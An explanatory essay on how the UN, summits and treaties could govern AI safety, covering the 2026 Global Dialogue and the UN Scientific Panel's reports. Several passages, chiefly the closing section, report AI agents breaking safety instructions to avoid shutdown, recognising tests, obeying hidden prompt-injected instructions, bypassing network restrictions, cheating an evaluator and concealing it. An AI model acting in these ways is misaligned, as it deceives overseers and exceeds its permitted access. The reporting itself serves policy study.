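# Governing AI safety through the United Nations, compared with summits and treaties

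## What do a UN process, a summit and a treaty each do?

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, whether through misuse or through behavior nobody intended. Governments pursue it through their own laws and by working together, which they can do in three main ways. They can use the United Nations, where all 193 members may take part. They can meet at a summit, where an invited group of governments endorses a declaration. Or they can write a treaty, which legally binds the states that consent to it. Much of the discussion concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time.

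### Problems that cross borders

Misuse is the simplest case. A model that can find flaws in software can find them for a criminal as readily as for the engineer who has to fix them. The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of 40 experts who assess evidence but do not recommend rules, reported that new models tested by companies in spring 2026 found many unknown flaws in major operating systems and browsers within weeks. One flaw, in a system with a reputation for unusual security, was 27 years old and let a remote attacker crash a machine with two malformed packets of data. The models' developers responded by limiting access to selected organisations, so private companies made a decision that affected computer security everywhere. Developers cannot restrict open-weight models in this way, because anyone can download the files and the developer cannot take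 them back. Other people can also train away the safeguards. If attackers then use such a model on a hospital, the government of the hospital's country may have no legal authority over the developer or the attackers.

AI agents are systems that plan and act towards a goal using tools such as a web browser. Loss of control would mean that an agent pursues something its operators do not want and they cannot reliably stop it. The Scientific Panel found no scientific guarantee that agents will follow instructions, and it reported laboratory cases in which systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down. Some models can also recognise when they are being tested, so passing a test may mean little. Experts disagree about how likely a severe loss of control is, but much smaller failures can also cross borders. A company in one country may build the agent, a customer in another may run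 it on rented servers in a third, and the damage may occur in a fourth. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's envoy for digital and emerging technologies, said at the UN's *Thematic discussion 3* in Geneva in July 2026 that such chains make it hard to determine which law applies and who is responsible.

Competition can also discourage companies from making AI safer, because testing takes time and safeguards can make a product less useful. A company that waits bears the whole disadvantage of the delay, while everyone benefits from the added safety. Governments face a similar problem when they regulate. Gill warned that developers may move to jurisdictions with weaker oversight, and *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN Secretary-General's expert High-level Advisory Body on AI, said that governments as well as companies may be tempted to cut corners. An agreement can help by assuring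 each government that the others will accept the disadvantages of regulating too, but only if governments can tell whether the others are doing so.

Most states can do little or nothing about AI safety alone. Their rules apply only within their borders, and the Advisory Body observed that leading AI companies often have more influence over how people use the technology than most countries acting alone. The United States could do more. It could impose precautions by domestic law on the institutions behind more than half of the notable models of 2025, but it could not impose them on Chinese developers or recall a model that people have already downloaded. National governments would also still do much of the work under any international arrangement. In *Network architecture for global AI policy*, Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues (2025) expected the response to harms such as bias, cyberattacks and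 privacy intrusions to come in significant part from national governments, with international cooperation aligning their approaches.

### Promises, soft law and binding law

Agreements between governments can differ in legal force. A political commitment is a public promise that is not legally binding. In 2009, for example, the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies, promised to phase out inefficient fossil fuel subsidies, but a government that kept its subsidies risked little more than embarrassment.

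Soft law is not binding either, but it sets general standards of conduct that governments, courts and companies later use as a reference. The usual example is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1948. It created no treaty obligations, but states later wrote much of it into two binding covenants. The distinction between a promise and soft law is blurry in practice, and a summit declaration can become soft law if enough governments copy its terms into their own rules.

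A state that accepts binding law cannot drop its obligations simply because they become inconvenient. Under the UN Charter, which is itself a binding treaty, a member that falls two full years behind on its contributions loses its vote in the General Assembly, unless the Assembly accepts that the cause was beyond the member's control. Few international rules have such an automatic penalty, and binding rules are not necessarily effective. A treaty with vague duties may well change less than a voluntary standard that every large customer insists on.

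### The three routes compared

| | UN process | Summit | Treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may take part | All UN members; often companies and civil society as speakers | Whoever the host invites | The states that negotiate it, and others that its terms admit |
| Who decides | Member states together, often by consensus | Each government, by endorsing the declaration or declining | Each state, by ratification |
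| Legal force | Usually a recommendation, or no agreed text at all | None; a political commitment | Binds the states that ratify |
| Who checks compliance | Nobody, unless members set up reporting | Nobody, unless governments volunteer reports | Whoever the treaty names, if it names anyone |

Consensus here means that states adopt a text without a vote because none formally objects. Ratification is the step after signature by which a state agrees to be bound by a treaty, and in many countries it needs parliament's approval. "UN process" is a loose term that covers General Assembly resolutions, expert bodies such as the Scientific Panel, and the Global Dialogue. The Global Dialogue is a yearly UN meeting on AI governance that began in Geneva in July 2026 and does not negotiate texts.

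Verification, the bottom row, means that others check whether a state or company is keeping a commitment. People tend to expect too much of treaties here. A treaty can be legally binding without including verification, so negotiators have to write it in, agree on who may inspect what, and find the money.

Which route looks best depends on whether one thinks legitimacy or deep cooperation is scarcer. In *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Camelli and de Mooij (2026) emphasise legitimacy. They concede that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich economies, and the G7 group of large democracies can move faster on technical standards, but hold that only the UN can bring everyone concerned into one forum. Kerry and colleagues worry more about depth. They argue that common ground narrows as a forum includes more countries, and they expect the closest cooperation among allies.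 They would keep many overlapping forums and let some of them fail. They wrote before the Global Dialogue existed, but they based their argument on the rivalry between the United States and China, which does not depend on how any meeting is designed. Both arguments can hold, because a forum that suits hearing from 193 governments may not suit drafting an inspection procedure.

The routes also overlap. States can negotiate a treaty at the UN, as they did with the Arms Trade Treaty of 2013, and the General Assembly can adopt its text, though the treaty then binds only the states that ratify it. Summits can start work that continues after they end. Governments at the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley in Britain in 2023, commissioned a series of scientific reviews. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) continued that series with more than 100 contributors,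 and the UN nominated one of the advisers. The Global Digital Compact, the agreement on digital cooperation that called for both the Global Dialogue and the Scientific Panel, came out of a summit that the UN held for its members in 2024.

### What the parts of the UN can do

The UN's organs have very different powers. The General Assembly, where each member has one vote and none has a veto, may discuss anything within the scope of the Charter. It approves the budget and can create new bodies, and it set up the Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue in August 2025. It cannot order a state to regulate a company. According to the United Nations' *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a guide for students, Assembly resolutions are recommendations, and only Security Council resolutions can be binding. The Council has 15 members. Once it has determined that a threat to peace exists, it can impose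 sanctions or authorise force, and every UN member has agreed to carry out its decisions. But any of its five permanent members can block such a decision. The United States and China are both permanent members, so the Council will not act against a developer in either country unless that country allows it. The Secretary-General heads the UN's staff and can warn of dangers, convene experts or offer to mediate, but cannot make law. Specialised agencies, such as the International Telecommunication Union and the World Health Organization, can develop standards and help governments apply them. According to the Better World Campaign's guide *UN, Explained*, they are separate bodies, each with its own membership, leadership and budget. The Advisory Body found in 2024 that no UN entity had a mandate covering AI comprehensively. The Charter also bars the UN from intervening in essentially domestic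 matters, except when the Council is enforcing its decisions.

### What an arrangement might be for

An international arrangement on AI could serve any of these functions:

- discussion, in which governments compare their rules and tell one another about incidents
- scientific assessment of what AI systems can do and how certain the evidence is
- norm-setting, where a norm is a shared expectation about how states or companies should behave, whether or not it is law
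- technical standards, which fix terms and tests
- verification
- enforcement, meaning that somebody imposes a cost on those who break a commitment
- help for poorer states, in the form of money, training or computing power

Technical standards cause a surprising amount of trouble. At the United Nations session in Geneva, Syed Ahmed of the Indian technology company Infosys described an attempt to match different countries' AI rules automatically, which did not work well. In an international industry standard, "transparency" meant that a model should be explainable, while in the EU's AI Act it meant evidence such as system logs. Work of this kind aims at interoperability, which means that countries can recognise each other's terms, tests and reports without having identical rules.

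The first few functions need little more than a place to meet, funding and willing experts, while verification and enforcement need a legal basis. In September 2024, the Advisory Body set out a similar list in order of "hardness". It reported the view from its consultations that the harder functions would first require treaty obligations, and that nobody had yet made the case for applying those functions to AI as a technology. It added that worsening risks could change this assessment. By July 2026, the Scientific Panel was reporting that the best score on FrontierMath, a test of mathematical reasoning, had risen from 19% to 88% in little more than a year, and that companies still set their own risk thresholds for holding back a model, without external verification. These findings are reason at least to revisit the 2024 assessment.

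### Two countries with most of the computing power, and 118 outside

Any of these arrangements has to deal with an AI industry concentrated in the United States and China. According to the Scientific Panel, in 2025 the United States had 75% of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, China had 15%, and the rest of the world had 10%. American institutions produced 59 notable AI models that year, Chinese institutions produced 35, and the rest of the world produced 13. Private companies accounted for 91% of the total. The cluster figures are approximate because they are based on where machines are located and exclude any secret ones, but other measures show a similar concentration. Camelli and de Mooij cite a 2025 estimate by the International Telecommunication Union that American and Chinese companies run more than 90% of the data centres that other organisations use for AI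 work. More than 150 countries have no such centre.

The other often-cited figure is 118, the number of countries outside the main efforts to govern AI. For its September 2024 report, the Advisory Body looked at seven initiatives from outside the UN, from the OECD's AI principles of 2019 to the ministers' declaration at the Seoul summit in 2024, and counted the states party to each. Seven states were party to all of them: Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States. The 118 that were party to none included 48 of the 54 countries in the UN's African group and 44 of the 54 in its Asia-Pacific group, but no country from its Western group.

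Later writers have applied the figure too broadly. In July 2026 the Scientific Panel, citing the UN's trade and development body, gave it as the number of countries not engaged in major discussions of AI governance. The original count covered only formal participation in seven initiatives, and it predates the Paris and Delhi summits and the Global Dialogue. It is reasonably accurate for mid-2024 and should be cited with that date.

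An agreement between the United States and China alone would cover about nine tenths of the known computing power, while one among the other 191 UN members would cover about a tenth. This difference explains much of the argument over routes. The other members still have some leverage, since the Scientific Panel also found steps in the supply chain where a single company has 80% or more of the world market. One such company is ASML, the Dutch maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Another is the chip manufacturer TSMC, but it is based in Taiwan, which has no seat at the UN.

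## What can the UN's dialogue between governments achieve?

In September 2024 the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI, which counted 118 countries outside the main AI initiatives, proposed a way to include them. It recommended that governments, companies and civil society meet at the UN twice a year, once mainly about opportunities and once mainly about risks. They would compare regulatory practice, discuss the reports of a scientific panel and work towards common understandings of how to implement AI rules. They would also voluntarily tell one another about serious AI incidents that had stretched or exceeded the capacity of a state's own agencies to respond.

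UN members adopted the Global Digital Compact on 22 September 2024, three days after the Advisory Body released its report. The compact committed them to a Global Dialogue on the margins of existing UN meetings but left the details to a second negotiation, which Spain and Costa Rica led from January 2025. A draft of 24 June added an explicit statement that the text did not cover military AI, according to Digital Watch's *Third revision of draft UNGA resolution for Scientific Panel on AI*. On 26 August 2025 the Assembly adopted the final version by consensus as resolution 79/325 (UN General Assembly, *Terms of reference and modalities*, 2025).

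Governments accepted less than the experts had proposed. The Dialogue meets once a year, and neither of the scheduled meetings focuses on risks. Governments also left out incident sharing. A government may still choose to describe an incident, but nobody is responsible for collecting such reports or passing them on.

### Two days a year and no negotiated text

The resolution has seven themes:

- safe, secure and trustworthy AI systems
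- gaps in countries' capacity to use and build AI
- the social, economic, ethical, cultural, linguistic and technical implications of AI
- the interoperability of different governance approaches
- human rights
- transparency, accountability and human oversight
- open-source software, open data and open models

Safety comes first on the list, but the Assembly tied all seven themes to the broader purpose of helping AI contribute to the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030, and closing digital divides. When the Assembly adopted the text, Iraq spoke for the Group of 77 and China and emphasised capacity-building, according to the UN record of the meeting. The Group of 77 is a bloc of 134 developing countries that negotiates jointly.

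The Dialogue meets for up to two days at a time, alternating between Geneva and New York. The president of the General Assembly appoints two ambassadors as Co-Chairs, one from a developed and one from a developing country. They choose the main topics and afterwards write their own report on the meeting, called the Co-Chairs' summary. States do not negotiate or adopt the summary, so governments cannot delete anything from it or hold each other to it.

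Participants are supposed to discuss only civilian uses of AI, which is awkward when the subject is frontier models, because military hackers can also use a model's ability to find software flaws. Speakers have not kept strictly to this rule. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) reported in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that Secretary-General António Guterres used his opening speech in Geneva to renew his call for controls on autonomous weapons.

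The Assembly also provided no new money from the UN's regular budget, so the Secretary-General has to support the Dialogue within existing resources. States, companies and foundations may contribute voluntarily, for example to pay for travel from developing countries. This means AI companies may help fund a meeting about how to govern them. As a safeguard, such contributions should be public.

### How talk could change what governments do

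A meeting on these terms does not bind governments, so any effect depends on what they do afterwards. One possible benefit is that they find out where their rules differ, which they must do before they can make those rules work together. In the Geneva session on safety, a science adviser from the foreign ministry of the United Arab Emirates said that no two regulators meant the same thing by "high-risk AI". The EU's AI Act sorts systems largely by use, the American approach is mostly voluntary and sector by sector, and some other countries require developers to register algorithms or label content. The same model can count as high-risk in one country, fall under light rules in a second and need a government filing in a third.

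Governments can also copy each other's work. According to the United Nations transcript, Yoichi Iida, an adviser to the Japanese government, told the same session how officials had compared the voluntary rules for advanced AI in the G7's Hiroshima AI Process code of conduct with those from ASEAN, the association of South-East Asian states. The officials found some gaps and many more similarities, and Iida suggested that other countries could make the same comparison with their own frameworks.

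Third, the dialogue could help governments form coalitions. A government with a particular worry about AI may not know which others share it, and a meeting this wide is an easy way to find out. The organisers also set up an AI Partnership Hub, a voluntary platform where governments and others list existing projects. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia, one of the two Co-Chairs, told reporters at the UN's *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that governments could set aside their ideological differences when it came to protecting children. Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, added that coalitions need not wait for all 193 UN members. Her example was India's response to Grok, a chatbot that let users undress women and girls in photographs. The feature disappeared soon after India objected. This is good evidence that a country with a large market has leverage over a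 developer, but India did not need a UN meeting to use that leverage.

Finally, discussion can prepare governments for later negotiations. Diplomats can agree on vocabulary and learn which questions are worth negotiating before legal obligations are at stake. The Advisory Body hoped in particular that talks between governments that are not natural partners would lay foundations for cooperation on safety standards and in a global crisis. An official who has to warn a rival government about a dangerous model will do so faster if she already knows whom to call.

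All of this is plausible, but attendance figures cannot show that any of it happens. Better evidence would be a regulator adopting a definition or incident form it learned about through the Dialogue, or a warning about an AI failure reaching other governments in time for them to act. Governments' statements in Geneva are public, so anyone can also check whether their positions have moved closer together by 2027. It will be hard to tell which changes the Dialogue caused. For example, Japan and its partners had already begun comparing their frameworks before July 2026, so the Dialogue can be credited only if other countries now do the same. Five months after Geneva, most of the published evidence is about what people said there, and it is too early to expect much else.

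### Geneva, 6–7 July 2026

Tammsaar and his fellow Co-Chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, held six months of consultations before the meeting and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only group that ranked capacity-building first, as Tanner and colleagues noted, while most other groups put safety first. The Co-Chairs condensed the seven themes into four discussions: opportunities, the divide between countries, safety and human rights. The safety discussion also covered interoperability, which the resolution had listed as a separate theme.

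Accounts differ about how many people came. On the first day, Tammsaar said there were more than 4,000 participants. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three scholars on EJIL: Talk!, the blog of the European Journal of International Law, puts the number above 4,200, from nearly 170 states. According to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, the summary gives figures of more than 3,000 participants, 163 countries and over 60 ministers. The higher totals may include people who registered but did not attend. The safest figure for countries is 163, since the UN now uses it too, and it means that at least 30 UN members sent no delegation. All 193 members were invited, but some commentators wrongly wrote that all of them had attended.

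The United States attended at a working level. Katie Strickland, a senior adviser in the White House science office, gave a speech about AI adoption, economic growth and the protection of liberty.

Guterres named safety as the first of four priorities. According to the UN text of his speech, he called for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common methods to evaluate and verify risks. He argued that when countries agree on how to test systems, measure risk and assign responsibility, safety spreads along with the technology. His call was the most direct statement about frontier models by a senior figure at the meeting. Carrying it out would take a lot of work, because governments would have to decide which models count as frontier systems, which dangerous abilities to test for, which results should delay a release, and who may see the results.

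The discussion of safe, secure and trustworthy AI took place the next morning and lasted almost three hours. Some speakers raised frontier risks. The lead writer of the International AI Safety Report said that AI could help attackers with severe weapons, including biological ones, and that keeping capable agents under human control was an urgent problem. A speaker from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, wanted standards that become stricter as agents become more autonomous, modelled on the levels 0 to 5 for self-driving cars. Probably the most demanding proposal of the morning came from a Scientific Panel member from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency. She argued that governments should set risk thresholds, that independent third parties should take part in evaluation, and that nobody should be allowed to deploy a system above the threshold.

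Government speakers were more general. France asked for joint work on the independent evaluation of models before release. Bangladesh wanted binding legal obligations as part of a wider framework. Pakistan's delegate argued that a country cannot trust AI it cannot assess, so the capacity to test AI is part of safety. Most other statements were about inclusion, human oversight, or connecting national rules without making them uniform.

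Comments on incident reporting were unusually specific. The Emirati adviser observed that several monitors track AI failures separately, that developers have no legal duty to report to them, and that nothing guarantees a lesson learned in one country will reach regulators elsewhere. Latvia gave the example of a European language model whose developers, while gathering data, had to filter out millions of articles from a coordinated disinformation network and had no channel for warning others. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to study bias in AI, said that incident reports should also record who was harmed, so that someone could later put it right.

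Most of the people who discussed testing and thresholds for frontier models in this session did not have such models of their own. The United States, China and the leading developers of these models did not speak. Ten governments made statements from the floor, and the British, Japanese and Emirati governments had representatives on the panels. The company speakers came from Infosys, the accounting firm EY, the AI governance firm Credo AI and a cable manufacturer in Dubai.

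### Four points of agreement, and frontier safety

López and Tammsaar released their 18-page summary on 8 September. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's office for digital technologies, gives the four areas in which they saw "emerging convergence". In shortened form they are:

1. AI holds great promise for development, provided that governments weigh opportunities against risks and build capacity as well as access.
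2. Gaps in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills still shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI, and closing them will take investment and cooperation.
3. Human rights, and in particular the protection of children from AI-related harms, deserve attention throughout the life of an AI system.
4. No government, company or institution can govern AI alone, and the UN offers a distinctive place to work on inclusive and interoperable approaches.

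A company could release an untested frontier model without clearly contradicting any of these points. The first refers to risks but does not name any. The second is relevant to safety if "capacity" includes laboratories that can test models, as Pakistan wanted, but a government could also satisfy it by buying computers for schools. The third, protecting children, is a real safety issue and the most concrete of the four, but it has little to do with loss of control or cyberattacks. The fourth allows for common tests and incident reports but does not require either.

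Rebecca Finlay of the Partnership on AI, a non-profit group, chaired the discussion at the July session with Costa Rica's minister, Paula Bogantes. Finlay's closing points included a shared minimum baseline, independent third-party testing and disclosure by companies, including incident reporting. None of these is among the four areas, and neither are Guterres's baselines for frontier systems. The full summary covers more than the four areas, so the omission does not mean that the Co-Chairs ignored the subject. They probably did not think governments agreed on it. The Center on International Cooperation's *Connecting the IISP-AI to the Second Global Dialogue on AI* (2026) quotes their acknowledgement that views still differ on the "scope, priorities and institutional forms of AI governance".

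### Complaints about the format, and some answers

Much of what governments said in Geneva was scripted. A post on EJIL: Talk! remarked that dialogues are not "concurrent monologues". In the safety session, panellists had three minutes each, floor microphones switched off when a speaker's time ran out, and several governments on the speakers' list did not appear when the chair called them. The organisers tried to make the discussion less formal by giving everyone four minutes to talk to a stranger and handing out sticky notes for participants to write down their priorities.

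Prepared statements are still useful, because they usually give the version of a position that a government is willing to defend, and others can compare one statement with the next. By comparing them, the same scholars found a difference that a less scripted discussion might have hidden. The statement of the Group of 77 and China did not refer to human rights, dignity or freedom, while the EU, Australia and Uruguay explicitly grounded their approach in human rights law.

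Universal membership also pulls the discussion towards what every member will accept. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) calls this trade-off between legitimacy and depth the central tension of the process. Baerbock more or less conceded the point when asked about real power for poorer countries, replying that "The UN is always the sum of 193 member states" (Stokel-Walker, *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, 2026). She also answered that willing states can go ahead without the rest. That is a good answer for children's safety, where many countries have leverage over companies that want their customers. It is weaker for frontier models as long as the governments that could control their development stay out of the coalition.

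It is harder to judge whether development is crowding out safety. Aneja and Gupta (2026), in *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, object to the assumption that more access to AI is always desirable, and they point out that the programme put opportunities and capacity ahead of safety and human rights. That order reflects the purpose the Assembly wrote into the resolution. The best reply to their objection is that most governments came because of development. EJIL: Talk! identifies universal access to AI, and the ability to govern it, as the one recurring theme that could deliver commitments. If a forum told 130 developing countries to discuss only loss of control, fewer of them would soon attend. Some capacity-building also improves safety directly, because a country with trained evaluators can check a developer's claims. Spending on connectivity or on AI tools for farmers, however worthwhile,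 does not improve safety directly, and governments should not count it as safety work.

Civil society groups were more visible than influential. Aneja and Gupta note with approval that these groups made the largest share of the written submissions, and that more than half of all written suggestions came from Asia and Africa. They also credit the Co-Chairs with asking participants how the Dialogue should work and what it could add to existing forums. Yet five coalitions complained afterwards, in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), that they had few opportunities to engage directly with governments and that women and Indigenous Peoples were underrepresented. They asked for help with visas and earlier confirmation of speaking slots. At the safety session, a researcher from the Centre for Responsible AI at an Indian Institute of Technology could not get a visa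 in time, so a colleague read out her statement on incident reporting.

The coalitions also wanted the Co-Chairs to endorse a precautionary approach and to call for bans or moratoria on certain uses of AI, including systems that meaningfully add to chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats. That would have been a clear position on frontier safety, but it does not appear among the four areas of convergence.

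Aneja and Gupta's most serious objection is that the Dialogue has no power to compel action. They argue that researchers and affected communities had documented many of the harms long before Geneva, and that action is still missing. They are right, and more spontaneous statements and timely visas would not change that. This is a reason to expect preparatory work from the Dialogue and to look elsewhere for enforcement. Participants in a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues were similarly divided. Several saw Geneva as the first real chance for governments of the Global South to shape AI governance, while others found the talks there abstract. One thought the UN could at best coordinate existing institutions.

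### New York in May 2027 and the Compact's review

The next Dialogue, in New York on 3–4 May 2027 alongside a UN forum on science and technology, has a harder task. The president of the General Assembly appointed Mutryce Agatha Williams of Saint Kitts and Nevis and Jihoon Cha of the Republic of Korea as its Co-Chairs on 16 October 2026, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. They must run the meeting and also hold consultations in which governments agree on "common understandings on priority areas" for international AI governance. Those understandings will feed into the high-level review of the Global Digital Compact. Tanner and colleagues place that review in May as well, but the General Assembly assigned it to its eighty-second session, which opens in September 2027.

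The Assembly did not define a common understanding or give it any legal force. But governments will have to agree to it, whereas López and Tammsaar could describe convergence as they saw it in the 2026 summary. Agreement will probably mean consensus, as is usual at the UN, so there will be more pressure in 2027 than there was in Geneva to settle for wording weak enough for every government to accept. Companies and civil society may contribute, but the consultations are between governments.

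The new Co-Chairs also have less time than their predecessors. Tammsaar said that he and López had worked for 248 days on the first Dialogue, while the new Co-Chairs have 199 days between their appointment and the opening in New York. They could continue consulting over the summer, since the review is not until September. A modest result on frontier safety seems possible in that time, such as agreed terms for describing incidents and test results, and Costa Rica has already proposed a practical list to start from. Agreement on when a developer must hold back a model does not seem possible yet. The participants whom Tanner and colleagues heard in July doubted that the General Assembly would produce much of substance unless the United States and China first cooperated on specific issues, such as how to respond to incidents involving open-weight models.

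Guterres's second term as Secretary-General ends on 31 December 2026. His successor could drop his call for baselines for frontier systems, because it was his own and not a commitment by member states. The change could also affect the Dialogue's practical work, since the Secretary-General's executive office is part of the joint secretariat that supported the Geneva meeting (UN, 2026). The Dialogue has no dedicated budget, so it depends on how much staff time the next Secretary-General is willing to give it.

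A third Dialogue is not certain either. The Assembly called for annual meetings but fixed the venues only for 2026 and 2027, whereas the Scientific Panel's members serve for three years. The Assembly left governments to decide at the Compact's review whether to continue the existing terms, and the same review will receive the Dialogue's first agreed text.

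## What can a UN scientific panel add?

Delegates who meet for two days a year have little time to establish facts. That is the job of the Scientific Panel, which reviews existing research on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI and has to report to each Dialogue.

### How shared evidence can change policy

Governments that disagree about a rule may disagree about facts, priorities or both. For example, one government may want outside testers to examine frontier models before release, while another objects. The second may believe that companies already test well enough, which is a factual claim, or it may accept that they do not and still prefer faster releases. An assessment that both governments trust can settle the factual claim. It will not change the preference, but both governments will then know what they disagree about.

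Shared evidence matters most to governments that cannot produce their own. The Scientific Panel says most countries, including many advanced economies, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Without shared evidence, a ministry that cannot test models itself would depend on what developers publish or what a larger ally tells it. According to Mila, a Quebec AI institute, the Panel's co-chairs described their first report as a common baseline for governments everywhere. The web page for the Panel's *Preliminary Report* offers the executive summary in all six official UN languages, but the full text only in English and French. A ministry can use the report to work out what to ask a developer, but it would still need trained staff or outside testers to check the answers.

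A public assessment also makes it harder for governments to claim ignorance of the risks it describes. "We can no longer say we did not know," Secretary-General António Guterres said at the launch (UN News, 2026). A minister who claims after a serious failure that nobody could have foreseen it will now have to explain why the government ignored a report available to every UN member. This pressure is political, and it is weaker on a government that never accepted the Panel's authority. The United States objected when the General Assembly appointed the members by recorded vote in February 2026.

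The Panel can do all of this without recommending anything. For example, it can report the finding that developers set their own risk thresholds without outside verification, but it can't recommend that governments require such verification, because its mandate rules out recommendations. The UN usually calls this approach "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

The members have not always kept to this distinction. In the preliminary report they wrote that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems", which is effectively policy advice. They also called a UN-based platform a promising place for continuous talks between developers, governments and scientists, which is awkward because the UN created the Panel. Other critics wanted more advice. Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* faults the Panel for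 not recommending reforms that would redistribute control over computing power and data, though that complaint is better directed at the governments that wrote the mandate.

### Forty members, three-year terms

An open call in autumn 2025 drew more than 2,600 applications from over 140 countries, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *FAQ*. Guterres recommended 40 people, and the General Assembly appointed them for three years. The 19 women and 21 men come from all five UN regions, with no more than two from any country, and the United States and China have two each. All members serve in a personal capacity, not as representatives of their governments. Their expertise extends well beyond building AI. For example, the panel's *Panel Members* page lists Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights online at the London School of Economics.

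At their first meeting, on 3 March 2026, the panel's members elected Yoshua Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs. Bengio is a Canadian computer scientist who received the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, and is co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that researches AI safety. Ressa is a journalist from the Philippines and a Nobel Peace Prize laureate.

The Panel must produce a report every year. It may also publish thematic briefs on issues of concern and update the General Assembly up to twice a year. Staff from the UN's digital office, the International Telecommunication Union and UNESCO support the work but do not direct it, and the UN does not review or approve the findings.

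### The preliminary report of July 2026

The Panel released its preliminary report on 1 July, 120 days after its first meeting. The report has about 40 pages of text and more than 380 references. The members synthesised published work and did no experiments. The report has no chapter on method, so readers cannot tell how the members searched the literature or chose between conflicting studies. This matters for safety because much of the evidence comes from companies. The report's account of what frontier models can do in cybersecurity, for example, relies heavily on documents from Anthropic, which developed the main model discussed.

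The report covers seven domains:

- the science of AI and where it may be heading
- applications in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

Safety has no domain of its own. Loss of control is in the same domain as water consumption and electronic waste, and the findings about testing are spread over several chapters.

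The panel's most useful safety findings are that companies design most of the methods for evaluating their own models, and that government experts mainly see the results developers choose to share. Its members contrasted this with medicines and aircraft, which independent bodies assess, and concluded that assurance about AI largely depends on developers' goodwill.

Meanwhile, the systems are improving quickly. The members cite research finding that the length of certain software tasks leading agents can complete doubled every four to seven months. On CyberGym, a test in which an agent must reproduce known flaws in real software, the best success rate rose from 22.6% to 83.1% in about a year. Agents are also easy to attack. Attackers got widely used coding agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts by hiding instructions in material the agents read. Models also produce unsafe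 outputs more readily in languages with little training data than in English, so the same product may be less safe in one country than in another. A panel with members from every region is well placed to notice such problems.

In their report, the panel members counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to company codes of ethics, and found that few include any measurement of whether they work in practice. Many policies require human oversight, but nobody has defined it in a way regulators can measure, and adding a human reviewer does not automatically improve results.

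Readers cannot tell how much the members disagreed, because the text includes no dissenting notes. According to a disclaimer, the text represents a broad consensus and no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm "their broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous".

The panel's members handled disagreement among other researchers unevenly. In the economic chapter, they explained which assumptions make forecasts of AI's contribution to productivity range from under 1% over ten years to a scenario in which output rises tenfold. They also compared a fall of roughly 15% in the relative employment of young American workers in exposed jobs with Danish data that show almost no effect. On loss of control, they wrote that the risk grows as systems gain autonomy, but they did not set out the opposing view or attach confidence ratings like those the UN's climate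 panel uses, so a reader cannot easily tell a well-supported result from a plausible worry.

The report's largest omission is military AI, which the Panel's mandate excludes. The members also left out malicious uses of chemical and biological technologies that touch on the military domain. On civilian misuse, they reported that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop biological agents, but that the extent of the resulting danger remains poorly understood. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) criticizes the report for defining AI as machines that perceive, learn and act, without mentioning the people who build and train them. He acknowledges that the members trace harm to design and deployment decisions elsewhere in the report. But governments sometimes copy definitions into law, so this one is worth correcting in the next edition.

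### Two briefs since July

Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests bypassed network restrictions, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They also compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. No human directed the individual steps. The Scientific Panel made this incident the subject of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, published on 21 September. The brief draws on disclosures by both companies, wider research and an investigation by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

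The Scientific Panel's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), says the immediate lesson was that basic cybersecurity practices had been missing. The members considered it a graver problem that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and conceal what they do. They did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. They described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, without recommending any. They noted that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern, which is a strong argument for the incident sharing that governments left out of the Dialogue.

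Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) reject the brief's framing in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*. They argue that the agents did what OpenAI had built them to do, and that the company's security and oversight failed. They object to passages that attribute motives to software, such as one in which agents "willingly took the risk of getting no reward at all". They would rely on corporate liability, which does not require settling whether AI could cause a catastrophe.

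The dispute matters because each diagnosis leads to a different remedy. If training produced unwanted goals, governments should pay for research on training and monitoring. If a company neglected its security, courts and regulators can already act. The two explanations are compatible, and the Panel discussed both security failures and liability. But its choice of case and vocabulary emphasized the agents, which shows that a body can influence policy without recommending any. On catastrophic outcomes, the members wrote that some experts find them plausible, others think them highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate exists. Tucker and colleagues doubt that this summary is neutral. The members were right not to invent a probability, but they could have said what evidence would change either side's mind.

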